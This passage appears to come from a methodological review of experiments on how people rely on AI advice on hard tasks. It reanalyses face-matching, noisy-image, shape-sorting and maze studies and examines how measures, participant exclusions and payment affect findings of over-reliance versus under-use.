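| Normal, 95% accurate | 71% | 80% |
| Normal, 5% accurate | 64% | 61% |
| Hard, 95% accurate | 58% | 65% |
| Hard, 5% accurate | 54% | 38% |

On hard pairs, the bad assistant lowered people's scores by 16 points, while the good one raised them by only 7. People with the good assistant would have scored 95% if they had always copied it, so they failed to follow much of its correct advice. On the same kind of pairs, people with the bad assistant accepted much of its wrong advice.

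Participants didn't know how accurate their assistant was and never learned whether an answer was right, so they could judge it only by how often it agreed with them. On normal pairs, where people working alone were right 67% of the time, a person would agree with the good assistant on about 65% of pairs and with the bad one on about 35%. On hard pairs, where people working alone were right 57% of the time, those agreement rates would be 56% and 44%. With 30 pairs, each person's agreement rate has a standard error of about 9 points, so people working on hard pairs could barely tell the two assistants apart. In a survey afterwards, they rated accurate and inaccurate assistants as about equally useful. Moderate reliance on both was reasonable given that uncertainty.

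Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues conclude that on hard tasks a bad assistant misleads people more than a good one helps them. That may be true, but the groups were small, and the bad assistant had more chances to affect the results. In every 100 hard pairs, it opposed about 51 first answers that were right, while the good assistant could correct about 40 that were wrong. As a share of these chances, the bad assistant's net harm was about 31% and the good one's net benefit about 18%. The pairs were also unusual in that 24 of the 30 in each set showed the same person, so someone who answered "same" every time would have beaten nearly every group.

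*Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance* (Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues, 2024) found a similar combination with photographs from ImageNet-16H distorted by phase noise. The analysis covered 34 people, who had six seconds to choose among four labels, then saw a classifier's suggestion and answered again. The classifier was right on 80% of the pictures at each difficulty level (easy, medium and hard), which avoids the confound in the ship experiment. The researchers used EEG recorded during the first answer to sort each person's trials into low and high mental workload.

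Participants switched from a right answer to a wrong suggestion much more often on high-workload pictures than on low-workload ones, but they were no more likely to accept a correct suggestion after a wrong first answer. An ideal participant would accept more correct suggestions on harder pictures, which suggests that participants under-used the classifier there. People and the classifier together were more accurate than either alone when workload was low, but less accurate than the classifier alone when workload was high.

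Part of the rise in over-reliance comes from how the researchers adapted relative self-reliance (RSR). Their version counts switches from one wrong label to another as over-reliance, and harder pictures produce more wrong first answers, which create more chances for such switches. Suppose someone switches in 30% of all disagreements. On wrong-cue trials, their RSR will be about 68% if 90% of their first answers are right but about 58% if 50% are right, even though they are no more willing to switch. The observed change was much larger, so the measure can't explain all of it.

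### Excluding the people who followed the aid

These results can also depend on which participants researchers analyze. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, asked 36 students to sort shapes as circles or ellipses. The hard shapes were close to the boundary between the two categories. In separate sessions, students worked alone, with an aid that was right 82% of the time, or with one right 50% of the time. They learned the correct answer after every trial.

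Wrong cues did more harm on hard shapes than on easy ones. Averaged over both aids, accuracy was 8 percentage points higher with correct cues than with wrong ones on hard shapes, and 4 points higher on easy shapes. The reliable aid's cues clearly affected accuracy, but the 50% aid's cues had no detectable effect, which makes sense because they carried no information.

Before the analysis, the researchers removed four of the 36 students for scoring below half on hard shapes when the reliable aid was wrong, which they took as a sign that these students weren't engaging with the task. But an ideal participant can score below half on those trials too. An ideal participant gives an 82% reliable aid a weight of L = ln(0.82/0.18), or about 1.52, and agrees with it on more than half of the trials where it is wrong if their unaided sensitivity (d') is below √(2L). That threshold is about 1.74, which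 corresponds to an unaided accuracy of 81%.

On hard shapes, the reliable aid gave each student 36 wrong cues. The last column below gives the chance that the rule would exclude someone who used the aid perfectly.

| Unaided accuracy on hard shapes | Ideal accuracy when the cue is wrong | Chance of exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | Under 1% |
| 85% | 62% | 5% |
| 80% | 48% | 55% |
| 75% | 33% | 98% |

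The rule could therefore have excluded students who found the hard shapes moderately difficult from the analysis for sensibly following the aid. It removes people who follow the aid a lot, but someone who ignores a helpful aid completely will pass as long as they can see the shapes reasonably well.

Removing a few students who often follow wrong cues can noticeably change the results of a small study. Suppose 32 students follow 20% of wrong cues and four follow 60%. The average is 24% with all 36 students and 20% without the four. The excluded students may have been inattentive, but their unaided scores on easy shapes would have been a better test of that. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues analyzed all 36 students in their second experiment, which mixed the aids at random, and again found that wrong cues did more harm on hard shapes.

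### More wrong cues followed, and still too little reliance

On hard tasks, some studies report over-reliance and others report under-use. Both can be correct because the studies measure reliance differently. Those that report over-reliance usually count every wrong cue that people follow, while studies of efficiency compare people with an ideal participant.

The next table applies the half-sized cutoff shift from the dot experiments to an 80% reliable cue at three levels of difficulty.

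| Unaided accuracy | Wrong cues followed | Ideal | Correct cues rejected | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 10% | 15% | 4% | 2% |
| 84% | 26% | 38% | 9% | 5% |
| 69% | 58% | 81% | 12% | 3% |

A participant who shifts this far relies on the cue too little at every level of difficulty, and most of all at the hardest, where they reject four times as many correct cues as they should. Compared with the ideal, they lose about half a point of accuracy on the easiest task and about two points on the hardest. But as the task gets harder, they also follow nearly six times as many wrong cues, so a researcher who counted only those would report a steep rise in over-reliance.

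The table doesn't rule out real over-reliance on hard tasks. Someone who thinks a poor assistant is good will follow too many wrong cues, as the face-matching participants with the 5% assistant did. People may also stop looking at evidence they could have used. But a rise in agreement with wrong cues isn't enough to show that either has happened.

### Degraded senses and harder problems

Only one of these experiments clearly degraded a sense: the one with noisy photographs. The others made the problem harder in different ways.

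| Study | What made the task hard | Could more effort find the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues | Noise in photographs | Rarely |
| Zhang, Zhou and colleagues | Similar shapes | Rarely |
| Tikhomirov and colleagues | Readings that were harder to tell apart | No |
| Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues | Faces that were hard to match | Sometimes |
| Zhang, Buchner and colleagues | Ambiguous biographies | Rarely |
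| Pharmer and colleagues | Two turns of similar safety | Sometimes |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Larger mazes | Yes |
| Cao and Huang | An extra mental rotation | Yes |
| *Guided By AI* | Fewer relevant posts to find | Yes |

Whether people can overcome a difficulty by working harder matters more than whether the difficulty is visual. In signal detection theory, a noisy photograph and an ambiguous set of readings both lower d', and the ideal response to a cue is the same for both. A biography with too little information to identify a profession poses much the same problem, even though its text is clear.

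A large maze shows people all the information they need to find the exit, so someone who copies a wrong exit from the AI has chosen not to spend the time checking it. Whether that choice is sensible depends on how much a right answer is worth. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the effect of payment with 114 people by paying either 1 cent or 50 cents for each hard maze solved. People followed fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher.

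The size of the bonus strongly affects how much time a maze is worth to participants. Copying an AI that is right 80% of the time earns 80% of the bonuses. Solving every maze correctly would add the other 20%, which averages 0.2 cents per maze at the low rate and 10 cents at the high one. For people who value their time at $12 an hour, roughly what the maze experiments paid, that justifies less than one second of work per maze at the low rate and 30 seconds at the high one. A 50 by 50 maze can easily take more than 30 seconds.

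A larger bonus should help much less when noise has made a picture unreadable, because extra effort can't restore the missing evidence. Researchers who want to know whether people will bother to check an assistant should therefore use a task like the mazes, or let participants get a clearer picture. Noise alone is better suited to studying how people weigh a cue against evidence they can't improve.
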